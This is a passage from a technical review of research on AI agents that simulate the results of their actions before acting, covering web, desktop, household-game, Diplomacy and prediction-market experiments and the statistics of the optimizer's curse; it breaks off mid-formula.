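The closest later test, *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), removes several of these problems. It uses 360 everyday tasks on a Linux desktop. At every step, a language model proposes three actions. The system saves the state of the desktop's virtual machine, tries each action, continues for up to three steps in total, takes screenshots and resets the machine. The same language model, acting as a judge, then looks at the screenshots and picks an action. The agent doesn't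 have to decide when to simulate, and simulating doesn't use up its steps.

True screenshots from two steps ahead raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate from 43.8% to 48.0% when it had 15 steps per task, and from 47.4% to 50.6% when it had 50. Screenshots from one step ahead made hardly any difference. The small gain mostly disappeared when the agent also had a written tutorial for each task. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest model in the test, completed 71.0% of the tasks with tutorials alone and between 70.1% and 72.3% with tutorials and true screenshots. The screenshots added little partly because a tutorial already describes much of what an action will do.

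Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify 2,116 failed attempts. The most common problem was that the agent could not tell whether it had finished, so the judge chose to end the task too early. The next most common was that the agent could not tell which future showed progress, and it often repeated an action that had already failed. This is better evidence that agents misread accurate predictions than Qian and colleagues had, because the turn limit can't explain these failures. The evidence comes from open models of one family, with at most 32 billion parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues note that larger models, or judges trained for the job, may do better. The result also depends on the task, since true outcomes improved an agent's choices in a household game.

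### Building the search around the agent

If an agent is bad at deciding how to use a copy of its environment, a program can impose a procedure. *ParallelWorld* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that an agent answers by moving around a simulated scene. A planner proposes several actions, and the program restores a saved state before trying each one. A verifier compares the results and keeps the promising branches. The agent then carries out only the first action of the best branch and searches again.

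Using the copy raised accuracy in 26 of 28 question categories compared with exploring one action at a time. Accuracy at noticing changes that happened out of view rose from 71% to 90%. Besides warning of mistakes, the copy shows the agent things it hasn't yet seen, such as what is behind a sofa, so the agent can in effect explore the real room without acting in it.

The number of options compared also mattered. In a separate robot test with 30 episodes per method, where an image generator predicted the outcomes, the robot succeeded in 23% of episodes without lookahead, 10% when the planner always compared two options, 37% when it always compared four, and 73% when it chose the number itself at each step. The samples are small, but requiring simulation by a fixed rule can evidently be worse than not simulating, as it was in Qian and colleagues' compulsory mode.

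### Training agents to decide when to simulate

Qian and colleagues suggest addressing this problem with training that rewards the agent for success and useful simulations and penalizes it for repeated simulations. Two other groups have tried similar training, but with learned simulators instead of exact copies.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, trained an agent to choose how many steps to look ahead, with zero as an option. The simulator was a language model that predicts the next state in text. The reward for each real step was

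r − λ·K − c

where r is the reward from the environment, K is the number of steps the agent looked ahead, λ is the price of each of them, and c is a small charge for taking another step. On 140 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, an agent that had only imitated expert play solved 99. One that had also learned from examples with lookahead, but without reinforcement learning, solved 100. With reinforcement learning it solved 124. Having the simulator was thus worth almost nothing until the agent had practiced with it. Some of the gain must come from ordinary practice at the game, because the same training also improved the agent's choice of actions. But choosing the horizon step by step also beat both a fixed and a random horizon, at lower cost.

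In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) trained phone agents based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that used the environment copy from Qian and colleagues (a different Qian) in only 7% of episodes. Their agent can call a simulator while it is reasoning. The simulator writes the code for the next phone screen and displays the result. In one example, the agent tests a tap, sees that it would miss the search bar, and corrects the position before touching the real screen.

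On the AndroidWorld benchmark, the untrained model completed 22.4% of tasks without the simulator and 28.7% with it. After training, it completed 39.8%, and simulator calls fell from about 4.2 to 1.8 per task. Han and Qian conclude that the agent learned to reserve simulation for important moments. The fall in calls is weak evidence for this, because the reward favored successful attempts with fewer calls than average. Removing that part of the reward lowered the success rate modestly, to 37.2%. Training also took place entirely inside the simulator. Han and Qian did not test the trained agent with the simulator switched off, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from looking ahead before acting.

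Training can also teach the appearance of foresight without the substance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, worked with self-simulation, in which the language model itself writes out what it expects to happen. When they trained a model on examples of such forecasts only in the last stages of its training, it produced forecasts in the right format that were often wrong. They call this the format-capability gap. Their remedy starts earlier, with a large number of action records to which they added summaries of what happened next. Later, the model earns a reward when events it predicted actually occur, and another based on how well its stated confidence q matches the outcome:

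I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the model's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is 90% confident gets 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. At 50% confidence, it would get 0.75 or −0.25. An agent trained this way has a reason to admit that it doesn't know how a plan will turn out, which is also when a look at an exact copy would be worth the most.

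## Web and household agents that imagine the result of each action

Most websites don't offer a copy where an agent could test a click. The agent can still look ahead if its language model writes out what each click would probably do. Simulating a click this way works on any site and can't place an order by accident. However, the same model usually predicts and judges the results, so one false belief about the website can distort both steps.

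### WebDreamer

WebDreamer is the web agent from the first section that clicked "Electronics" after predicting and scoring the results of its options. In its main version, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposes actions, discards those that look irrelevant, predicts the results of the rest and scores the predictions. It discards actions before predicting because simulating all of them can add noise.

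Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of real websites. GPT-4o completed 26 tasks when it chose its actions directly and 37 with WebDreamer. This is an early result from a small sample, and the automatic grader agreed with human graders only 85% of the time. But WebDreamer also improved results on two other benchmarks, from 21 to 26 of 104 tasks and from 41 to 55 of 233. The 233 tasks ran on private copies of websites, where an agent could also search by actually clicking and then resetting the site. An agent that searched this way solved 61 tasks but took 12 to 16 minutes per task, compared with 3 or 4 for WebDreamer.

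The gains depended on which model made the predictions. When the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B made them, WebDreamer did slightly worse on two of the three benchmarks than an agent that didn't simulate. After Gu and colleagues trained the small model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, it came close to GPT-4o on all three.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one action ahead. Prediction errors grow with the horizon, as they did for the learned game models. Gu and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o had to imagine the agent's next action as well, it tended to invent a helpful one, even if the page it had just predicted had no button for it. Every option then seemed to lead toward the goal, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

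*SIMURA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead shortened the imagined plans by having its agent simulate broad actions, such as "explore the website", each of which can stand for many clicks. The agent completed up to 124% more tasks than a matched agent without simulation. These experiments also used models from 2024.

### What the models could and couldn't predict

At about the same time as WebDreamer, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, directly tested how well language models predict the result of an action. They showed four models a web page and an action, and asked which of two similar pages would come next. The models were right 55% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Accurate predictions would have been useful, because GPT-4o picked the right action out of ten 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also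 saw the page each action led to.

Chae and colleagues then compared several simulators on 200 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. An agent that scored its options without any predictions solved 36 tasks. It solved 35 with predictions from GPT-4o-mini, which was given only two examples, and 44 with predictions from a small model trained on recorded page changes.

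Training helped only when the model learned to describe what had changed. A version trained to write out the entire next page solved only 29 tasks, probably because most of a page stays the same after a click, so the model mostly repeated what was already there. Of 50 faulty predictions from the version trained to describe changes, 42% described something that would not be there, such as products the shop didn't sell, and another 24% were correct but too vague to be useful.

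A year later, *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models a similar choice between two pages. The models chose correctly 77% to 86% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81%, although a model of the same name had done little better than guessing in Chae and colleagues' test. The prompt, the sample of pages or the exact version of the model must therefore make a large difference.

The models did much worse when they had to write a complete plan from the first screen. Only 50% to 65% of these plans matched the software's official instructions. It makes sense that a model would know what a visible button does without knowing what a particular program shows three screens later. The share of matching plans rose to between 85% and 95% when the models could read retrieved tutorials first, but part of that gain is to be expected, since the judge compared the plans with the same kind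 of tutorial. The test also covered only 40 tasks.

Mei and colleagues' agent, R-WoM, therefore retrieves tutorials before it simulates. On desktop tasks for which tutorials existed, Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 59.1% on its own, 60.4% with tutorials but no simulation, 62.1% with WebDreamer and 67.8% with R-WoM. With tutorials, simulation worked best when it looked about three steps ahead, up from about two. On other desktop tasks, which lacked official tutorials, WebDreamer scored 1.4 points lower than the plain agent with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and 0.5 points higher with Claude 4.5. Mei and colleagues also found that WebDreamer processed about seven times as much text as the plain agent. GPT-4o's large gain on Online-Mind2Web is thus a poor predictor of how much self-simulation helps later models.

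### Exploring a website first

An agent can look up the recorded result of an action instead of asking a model to predict it. *WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this, first presented as *ATLAS*. Before the agent gets any task, several simpler agents explore the website and record which page followed each action. A language model summarizes what changed and which new actions became available. It also notes the site's rules, such as a date field accepting only one format. During a task, the agent proposes several actions, retrieves their recorded results and compares sequences of actions before it clicks.

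The agent discounts a sequence for uncertainty by multiplying its value by 1 − U for each step, where U is the uncertainty about that step's result. A sequence of three steps with an uncertainty of 0.1 each would keep 0.9³, or about 73%, of its value. If the explorers never tried an action, the lookup returns only a generic placeholder.

ATLAS completed 63.0% of the 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena, compared with 47.9% for the agent it builds on. Adding only the summarized record of the site raised the older agent's score to 57.4%. Adding the raw pages without summaries lowered its score from 47.9% to 44.8%, which fits Chae and colleagues' result with whole pages. Cheng and colleagues did not test the record and the high-level planner together without lookahead, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 5.6-point gain came from lookahead.

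Cheng and colleagues point out that the lookup avoids actions that can't be undone, because it doesn't run anything. This is true during a task, but the explorers had to perform each action for real to record its result. That is harmless on WebArena's copies of websites, but on a live shop, recording what happens after an order is placed would mean placing a real order. A recorded result can also become outdated, and the same "Checkout" button does different things depending on what is in the cart.

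A prediction also has to be specific enough to tell the possible actions apart. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) shows WebDreamer's simulator describing the result of the wrong action, and another system reproducing a long page in which hardly anything had changed. The paper's remedy is to train the simulator on pairs of actions available on the same page. A judge reads the predicted result of one action, without knowing the action, and picks which of the two pages the actions led to matches the prediction. The simulator earns a reward if the judge picks correctly. Agents using the trained simulator completed more web tasks.

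### Changing only the note

Gu and colleagues tested whether simulation caused WebDreamer's gains by removing it and scoring the actions alone. Most of the gain disappeared. But this also removed the text about each action, which might have helped even if its predictions were worthless. Medical researchers address a similar problem by comparing a pill with a placebo rather than with no treatment. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, used the same kind of control for lookahead.

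Chen and Chen used ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out household tasks such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. The agent types commands like "go to countertop 1" and reads what happens. From 267 games, they took 1,590 decisions, each with four candidate actions. One of the four was always impossible at that moment, such as taking a cup from a table the agent had already left. A conventional planning program, which was given the location of every object, computed how many steps to the goal would remain after each action, so choices could be graded exactly. Random choices would have been right about 26% of the time.

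The rest of the procedure followed WebDreamer. A language model rated each action from 1 to 9, and the highest-rated action was chosen. Only the short note attached to each action varied. The table shows how often three open models chose correctly without notes, and how many percentage points each kind of note added or subtracted.

| Note on each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
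|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length as the self-simulation | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Purpose of the action, without a prediction | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| Self-simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Self-simulations shuffled among the four actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True result with success and failure flipped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True results shuffled among the four actions | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
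| True result without the objects it reveals | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

The models did use the notes, since false notes misled them and true ones helped. But the notes they wrote themselves made almost no difference.

The gains from true results also overstate what a better simulator could achieve. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to look somewhere new, and only someone who already knew where the object was could be sure of choosing it. True results raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points because they showed what was inside the drawer. Without the lists of revealed objects, the gain for the two larger models shrank to about 2.5 points. That is closer to what a simulator could offer if it modeled the game's rules perfectly but had no information about what was in closed drawers.

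### Whether an action will work at all

The most important property of the self-simulations was whether they correctly predicted that an action would work or fail (executability). In one example, the Llama model's agent is standing at a garbage can and has just seen the CD it needs. Without notes, it correctly rates taking the CD (7.34) above going to the garbage can (6.82). Its self-simulation then describes arriving at the garbage can and finding the CD, although the agent is already there and the game would only reply "Nothing happens." The rating of this useless move rises to 7.47, and the agent chooses it. With the true result, the rating would have dropped to 5.04.

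Llama's self-simulations predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions, compared with 27% for Gemma's and 25% for Qwen's. All three models were bad at predicting which objects an action would reveal, but this had little or no effect on their choices. When Llama's self-simulations correctly predicted success or failure for all four actions, its accuracy rose by 10.7 points. When self-simulations got success or failure wrong for even one of the four, they lowered accuracy for every model.

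Qwen and Gemma spotted most of the impossible actions but gained nothing either, because they mostly spotted the ones they would have avoided anyway. When Qwen already rated the impossible action lowest without a note, its self-simulation predicted the failure 84% of the time. In the other decisions, where a warning could have been more useful, it predicted the failure only 62% of the time. With self-simulation, the share of decisions in which the models chose an impossible action went from 20.7% to 20.8% for Llama, from 3.7% to 3.9% for Qwen and from 2.6% to 2.8% for Gemma.

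Having a model check its first judgment by simulating the result itself adds little protection, because both draw on the same knowledge and so tend to fail together. In the first section's example, a weak test and a weak undo were good enough together because they failed independently.

Information from outside the model did help. Reading Qwen's self-simulations raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points and cut its rate of impossible actions from 20.7% to 12.5% of decisions. Gemma, whose knowledge of the game was already about equal to Qwen's, gained nothing from them, and Llama's over-optimistic self-simulations made both larger models perform worse. Using the real game to correct only the predictions of success and failure raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Llama and by a little over 2 points for the others.

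Chen and Chen also asked the models to check an action's requirements before predicting its result. The models then described far fewer impossible actions as successful (32% for Llama, 11% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma), but only Qwen's choices improved, by 1.3 points. Llama now predicted failure for a quarter of the actions that would have worked.

### Why self-simulation still helped over whole games

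Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 complete games of up to 40 steps each. At each step, the agent drafted eight actions, kept up to four different ones, attached notes to them, and performed the highest-rated one.

| Method | Qwen: games solved | Qwen: average steps | Gemma: games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, without ratings | 74.6% | 17.4 | 77.6% |
| Ratings without notes | 81.3% | 17.3 | 70.9% |
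| Purpose of each action | 86.6% | 15.8 | 73.9% |
| Recalled observation | 87.3% | 14.7 | 72.4% |
| Self-simulation | 90.3% | 13.7 | 76.9% |
| Shuffled self-simulations | 76.1% | 20.8 | not tested |
| True result | 88.8% | 12.7 | 77.6% |

Self-simulation now helped Qwen as much as the true result did. Qwen solved 109 games with ratings alone, 121 with self-simulation and 119 with true results. Yet its predictions were often wrong. When the agent went somewhere new because its self-simulation had placed the object there, the object was there only 32% of the time.

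The recalled observation is the most informative comparison because it doesn't predict anything. If the agent is considering a move to shelf 3, the note repeats what the agent saw there before, or records that it hasn't been there yet. With these notes Qwen solved 117 games, an improvement two thirds as large as the one from self-simulation.

Chen and Chen conclude that self-simulation mostly restates information the model already has. At a single decision with four given options, the model is already using that information, so repeating it changes nothing. During a game, the record of past steps gets long, and a bare command such as "go to shelf 3" doesn't restate that shelf 3 was empty, whereas the self-simulation of that move repeats what the agent saw there. In one game, Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without self-simulation, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the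 safe, and then went through all twelve shelves again until it ran out of steps. With self-simulation, it tried an armchair, a sofa and several cabinets, found a watch in a drawer where it had not predicted one, and finished in 16 steps.

This explanation fits the results well, but memory doesn't fully account for them. The 32% is about twice the 16% rate at which first visits revealed the object without notes. Qwen's idea of where people keep watches is a weak prediction about an unseen room, and one could reasonably call it a world model, though Chen and Chen count it as something the model already knew. Both descriptions fit the data, and in either case, writing the guess next to each action helped the agent use it.

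Gemma's results are less encouraging. Taking the model's first choice solved 104 games. Using ratings without notes reduced that to 95, and self-simulation raised it to 103. Imagining the results of actions therefore recovered most of the games lost by using ratings, but didn't improve on Gemma's first choice.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict what it would observe after an action, then had it play ALFWorld. Its success rate per attempt rose from 11.5% to 37.3%. When the training instead rewarded it for matching observations from the wrong moments, the rate still reached 34.6%, although only 27% of its predictions were correct, compared with 57% under the original training. With rewards decided by a coin toss, the rate reached 30.4%.

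All the trained versions repeated themselves less and compared more options before acting, so much of the benefit came from these better habits. When the agents no longer received a list of allowed actions, the version trained on true observations scored 9.0%, while the other two scored more than 14%. Almost two thirds of the actions it tried failed.

### How far the placebo result reaches

Chen and Chen tested one text game, ALFWorld, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. They looked only one step ahead, used open models with at most 31 billion parameters, and turned off Qwen's extended reasoning. Each result over whole games comes from one run, so the four-game difference between self-simulation and recalled observations may be due to chance. The tests of single decisions always included exactly one impossible action, which makes executability more important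 than it might be elsewhere. Larger models may encode more about their environment than they use when they rate an action without a predicted result. If so, self-simulation might help them even at a single decision.

The results show that Gu and colleagues' comparison could not rule out restatement as the source of WebDreamer's gains on real websites, but they don't show that it was the source. A web page is longer and messier than a line of ALFWorld text, so both reminders and real predictions might help more there. Placebo notes would distinguish their effects on a website as well.

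For an agent that can do damage, the experiment's most important limit is that mistakes in ALFWorld do little harm. An impossible action wastes one step and changes nothing. On a real website, the dangerous actions are usually ones that succeed, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket. The experiment doesn't test whether a model would predict that kind of harm.

### Errors that matter for the decision

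Qwen's agent did well even though most of the objects it imagined were not there, but a single wrong prediction about whether an action would work could lead to a bad choice. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) studied this difference in a setting where they could control the errors exactly. An agent on an 8-by-8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a colored marker and objects that move at random.

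Wang and colleagues started from exact predictions and added random errors to chosen numbers. They measured the result as

(1/H) · Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ · (predicted value − true value)²

where the sums run over the H predicted steps t and the twelve numbers j, and wⱼ is the weight of number j. Equal weights give the ordinary total error. Setting the weights of the distractions to zero gives what Wang and colleagues call decision-relevant prediction error.

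Two simulators had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but very different success rates. The agent reached the goal in 97% of attempts when the errors were only in the distractions, as often as with exact predictions, but in only 37% when they were mostly in the six numbers relevant to its decisions. Across 48 simulators of this kind, total error was a poor guide to success, while error in the relevant numbers ranked the simulators almost perfectly. This is partly by design, because the planning program read only those six numbers. A language model that reads a whole description of a page might well be distracted by an error in an irrelevant detail.

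Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version, the color of the marker determined which of two exits was the goal and which was a trap. A simulator that was unreliable about the color had done no harm in the first task, but in this one it reduced the agent's success rate from 97% to 82%. With another simulator, whose total error was slightly larger but involved a detail irrelevant to the task, the agent still succeeded 97% of the time. Similarly, a web simulator that ignores delivery dates could be good enough for comparing prices but not for buying a present that has to arrive by someone's birthday.

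Wang and colleagues also trained simulators on recorded moves, but for these simulators their measure, decision-relevant error, did not reliably predict success. The simulator with the lowest error led to success in only 4% of attempts. It had learned to predict only the six relevant numbers, and over several steps its predictions drifted into states unlike any in its training data. The measure also requires knowing in advance which parts of the state matter, and an attempt to estimate this from data didn't work.

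Rare events caused the most complete failure. One simulator learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. Its average errors were small, and its total error was similar to that of simulators with which the agent succeeded 97% of the time. But when the agent did pick up the key, the simulator predicted a value of 0.19 instead of 1 for "carrying the key", which was too low for the door to open. It therefore predicted that every plan that went through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Wang and colleagues recommend testing such events separately. A web simulator could predict the results of thousands of ordinary clicks correctly and still miss the one button that charges a credit card without asking for confirmation, and that error would hardly change its average accuracy.

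## Diplomacy and prediction markets: when other people also act

In ALFWorld, nothing moves unless the agent moves it. In a market or a war game, other people act at the same time, and the result of the agent's action depends on what they do. A simulator of such an environment has to model both how the environment works and what everyone else will do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They tested language models on records of the board game Diplomacy and of Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events.

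### Predicting the next board

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to capture provinces called supply centers. All players write their orders in secret, and the orders then take effect at the same time. The rules involve no randomness, so a program called the rules engine can compute the exact next board from everyone's orders. In the main experiments, players could not exchange messages.

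The language model reads the current board and predicts the next one. In the first task, it also gets the orders of all seven players. In the second, it gets only the orders of one player, the agent, which is all that an agent would have when planning a move. The probability of a next board o after the agent's orders a is then

P(o | a) = Σ P(b) · P(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over every combination b of orders that the other six players might give, and P(b) is the probability of that combination given the game so far. The first task tests only the last factor, the rules. The second also requires P(b), a model of the other people.

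Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples from the game records. It then predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time in the first task and 20.8% in the second. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, without such training, scored 40.5% and 7.5%.

Part of this drop is unavoidable, because one wrong unit makes the whole board wrong. If the other players have 20 units and a predictor gets each order right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. But the models were also far less accurate than 90%. Qwen3-8B got 30.7% of the other players' orders right when it had to write them down, and DipNet, an older program trained to imitate human players, got 45.9%. On a more lenient score that compares units one by one, Qwen3-8B reached 97.7 out of 100 in the first task and 84.3 in the second, where predicting that nothing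 changes scores 81.5.

In both tasks, the models did worst in movement phases, when units compete for the same provinces. Qwen3-8B correctly predicted 30.8% of the boards in these phases when it knew all the orders, and 1.8% when it knew only the agent's. In the simpler phases, when beaten units retreat and players add or remove units, it predicted 100% with all the orders and 40% with only the agent's.

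### More data, larger models and longer histories

More training data taught the models the rules but very little about the players.

| Model and number of training examples | All orders known | Only the agent's orders known | Only the agent's, movement phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 5,000 | 48.9% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 20,000 | 59.7% | 20.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 320,000 | 88.4% | 25.4% | 1.9% |
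| Qwen3-8B, 20,000 | 65.1% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 320,000 | 93.8% | 24.4% | 1.9% |

Longer histories could reveal a player's habits or plans. Adding the previous phase to the input raised GPT-6-Sol's accuracy in the second task from 7.5% to 11.9%, but with ten previous phases it was 9.8%. A fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from 19.9% to 22.2% with one previous phase and scored 20.8% with ten. GPT-6-Luna, another OpenAI model, got steadily worse as the history grew. In movement phases, no model reached 2% with any length of history.

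Asking the models to predict the other players' orders before predicting the board helped a little. Qwen3-8B rose to 22.9% and GPT-6-Sol to 11.9%. When the engine computed the board from GPT-6-Sol's predicted orders, the score rose to 17.1%, so some of that model's errors came from misapplying the rules. An agent playing Diplomacy can avoid those errors by using the engine. Running DipNet's predicted orders through the engine gave 24.7%, about as good as the best fine-tuned model.

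### Forecasting a price and predicting one's own effect on it

On Polymarket, a share costs between 0 and 1 dollar, and its price can be read as the probability of the event. The models predicted whether the price would fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. Qwen3-8B was right 65.5% of the time when it was given all the orders that traders placed in that hour, and 60.2% when it was given only the agent's. The drop is smaller than in Diplomacy partly because the agent in these examples had just placed a large order, which can move the price by itself. For Qwen3-1.7B, adding the other traders' orders raised accuracy by only about 1 point in such cases, compared with about 22 points when the agent did nothing.

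Models that forecast prices well did not always predict the effect of the agent's own orders. Ni and colleagues reversed the agent's orders, swapping purchases and sales, and compared the predicted change with the average response in past trades. The fine-tuned models got the direction right in only 52% of cases, often failing because they predicted little or no effect. GPT-6-Sol got it right in 84% and GPT-6-Luna in 94%, although both forecast prices less accurately. The past trades can't establish cause and effect, since traders may buy because they expect a rise. But an agent choosing between buying and selling would get little help from a simulator that predicts nearly the same price for both.

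*Building Social World Model with Large Language Models* reports better results on a related problem, predicting how beliefs on Polymarket and the similar site Kalshi change after major events. Its model clearly outperformed general-purpose forecasting models. These forecasts are useful to a trader, but they cover the market's reaction to news, and a lookahead agent also has to predict how the market will react to its own order.

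### Several steps ahead, and actions nobody took

To look five phases ahead in Diplomacy, a model has to predict each new board from its own previous prediction. At the fifth step, Qwen3-8B scored 94.1 on the unit-by-unit measure when it received every player's real orders at each step, and 55.4 when it received only the agent's. Seeing the true board before each prediction raised the agent-only score to 86.5, so most of the loss came from errors that accumulated from step to step, as in the learned game models. The model predicted the whole fifth board correctly in 13.2% of cases with all orders and in none with only the agent's.

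Lookahead also requires predictions for actions that the agent didn't take. Ni and colleagues replaced the agent's recorded orders with others and used the engine to compute what would have happened. When the replacement made no difference to the next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 59.6% of those cases if it knew only the agent's orders, and in 29.4% if it knew everyone's.

The players write their orders in secret, so changing the agent's orders cannot change anyone else's in the same phase. If a model predicts different opponents' orders for each of two options, comparing the options partly means comparing two guesses about the opponents. The agent in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) avoids this by scoring every candidate against the same sampled opponents' orders.

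### Plans that worked inside the model

Ni and colleagues next tested whether plans made inside a language model worked in the real game. DipNet played the agent and all its opponents, and the agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centers after 10 phases as at the start. In the game engine, it succeeded from 65.0% of 500 starting positions. When Qwen3-8B simulated the game instead, receiving only the agent's orders and predicting everything else, the agent succeeded from 82.8%. But when Ni and colleagues replayed the agent's orders from those simulated games in the engine, it succeeded from only 42.2%. With GPT-6-Sol, the agent succeeded from 83.6% in the simulation and 39.8% in the replay.

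When Qwen3-8B was given everyone's orders, its predictions were no longer too optimistic compared with the engine. The agent succeeded in 55.6% of the imagined games and 50.6% of the replays. The excess optimism therefore came from the imagined opponents, who were probably too passive. But replaying a fixed list of orders is a harsh test. An agent that checked the real board after each phase and replanned, as WebDreamer does with web pages, would avoid some of these failures.

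A second test let the agent replan at every movement phase. DipNet proposed up to 10 sets of orders, a language model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the set with the most predicted supply centers, with a small bonus for surviving units. When the model was given the opponents' orders, more candidates led to larger real gains. With 10 candidates, a Qwen3-1.7B trained on 320,000 examples did nearly as well as the engine. When the same model was given only the agent's orders, choosing among candidates gained the agent almost nothing. In a further run, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept growing as the number of candidates rose to 32, but the real gain did not.

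### The optimizer's curse

This gap between predicted and real gains can arise even if the predictions are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate.

Suppose there are n options with the same true value v. Each estimate is v plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The agent picks the highest estimate, so it tends to pick the option with the luckiest error. Let F(x) be the probability that one error is below x. All n errors are below x with probability F(x)ⁿ. For ten options, this reaches one half where F(x) = 0.933, which is 1.5s above zero. The largest of the ten errors is thus as likely to be above 1.5s as below it. Its average is slightly higher, because very large errors pull it up:

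average largest error = ∫ x · n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) dx

where f is the density of a single error. This gives 0.56s for two options, 0.85s for three and 1.54s for ten. For a hundred, the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51s. The agent therefore overrates its choice by about one and a half standard deviations with ten options and two and a half with a hundred, although it doesn't overrate a typical option at all.

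The options need not be equal for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. Let c be the chosen option and b the best one. The estimate of c is at least as high as the estimate of b, and the true value of c is at most the true value of b. So the error for c, its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the error for b. The error for b is zero on average, because b is the same option whatever the estimates are, so the average error for c is zero or more.

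The curse is smaller when the options differ in true value. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54s on average. The original article gave 0.22s, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to a mistake in the simulation. Errors that all options share also matter less, because they raise or lower every estimate together. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the average overestimate of 1.54s for ten options falls by half. This is one benefit of scoring every candidate against the same set of opponents' orders.

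Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes the estimate wrong, not necessarily the choice. If ten options are equally good, picking the most overrated one does no harm. But an agent can usually also do nothing, and then the estimate matters. Suppose ten actions each have a true value of −1, doing nothing is worth 0, and s is 1. A single action looks better than doing nothing 16% of the time, and the best-looking of the ten does so 82% of the time. With a hundred actions, the agent would almost always do something harmful.

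In the Diplomacy test, the engine found better orders when it had more candidates, so the candidates did differ in quality. The model's ranking must have contained almost no information about which were better, so the agent's choices mainly reflected errors in the ranking. Some of the optimism may have had another cause, because the model also predicted too much success in the replay test, where the agent didn't choose among simulated options.

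### When more options make the real result worse

If all estimates are equally noisy, choosing the highest is no worse on average than choosing at random. Choosing the option that a learned model scores highest can be worse than random, because the model's errors are often largest for unusual options. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) describes a simulated robot that used a scorer trained on 500 comparisons to choose among slightly altered copies of a good action. On a drawer-opening task, a single altered copy earned 755 points on average. With 16 or more copies to choose from, the highest-scored one earned only 530. A scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons helped with any number of copies.

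Considering more candidate plans can also improve the choice slightly while the estimates get worse. In an experiment in *Search or Scoring?* (2026), as the number of candidates increased from two, the predicted cost of the chosen plan fell from 0.80 to 0.53, but its real cost fell only from 0.65 to 0.51. The gap between the chosen plan and the best one available grew from 0.07 to 0.30.

A model may rank ordinary plans better than chance but be useless on the plans that a search produces. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that, in a simulated maze, a world model picked the best of eight plans 27% of the time when the plans came from recorded movements, about twice the rate of guessing. When the plans came from a search, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than guessing. A search has already selected plans with high predicted scores, so much of the remaining difference between those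 scores may be error.

### Correcting the estimates, and what it costs

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate toward what is typical for options of that kind. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation t, the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) · t² / (t² + s²)

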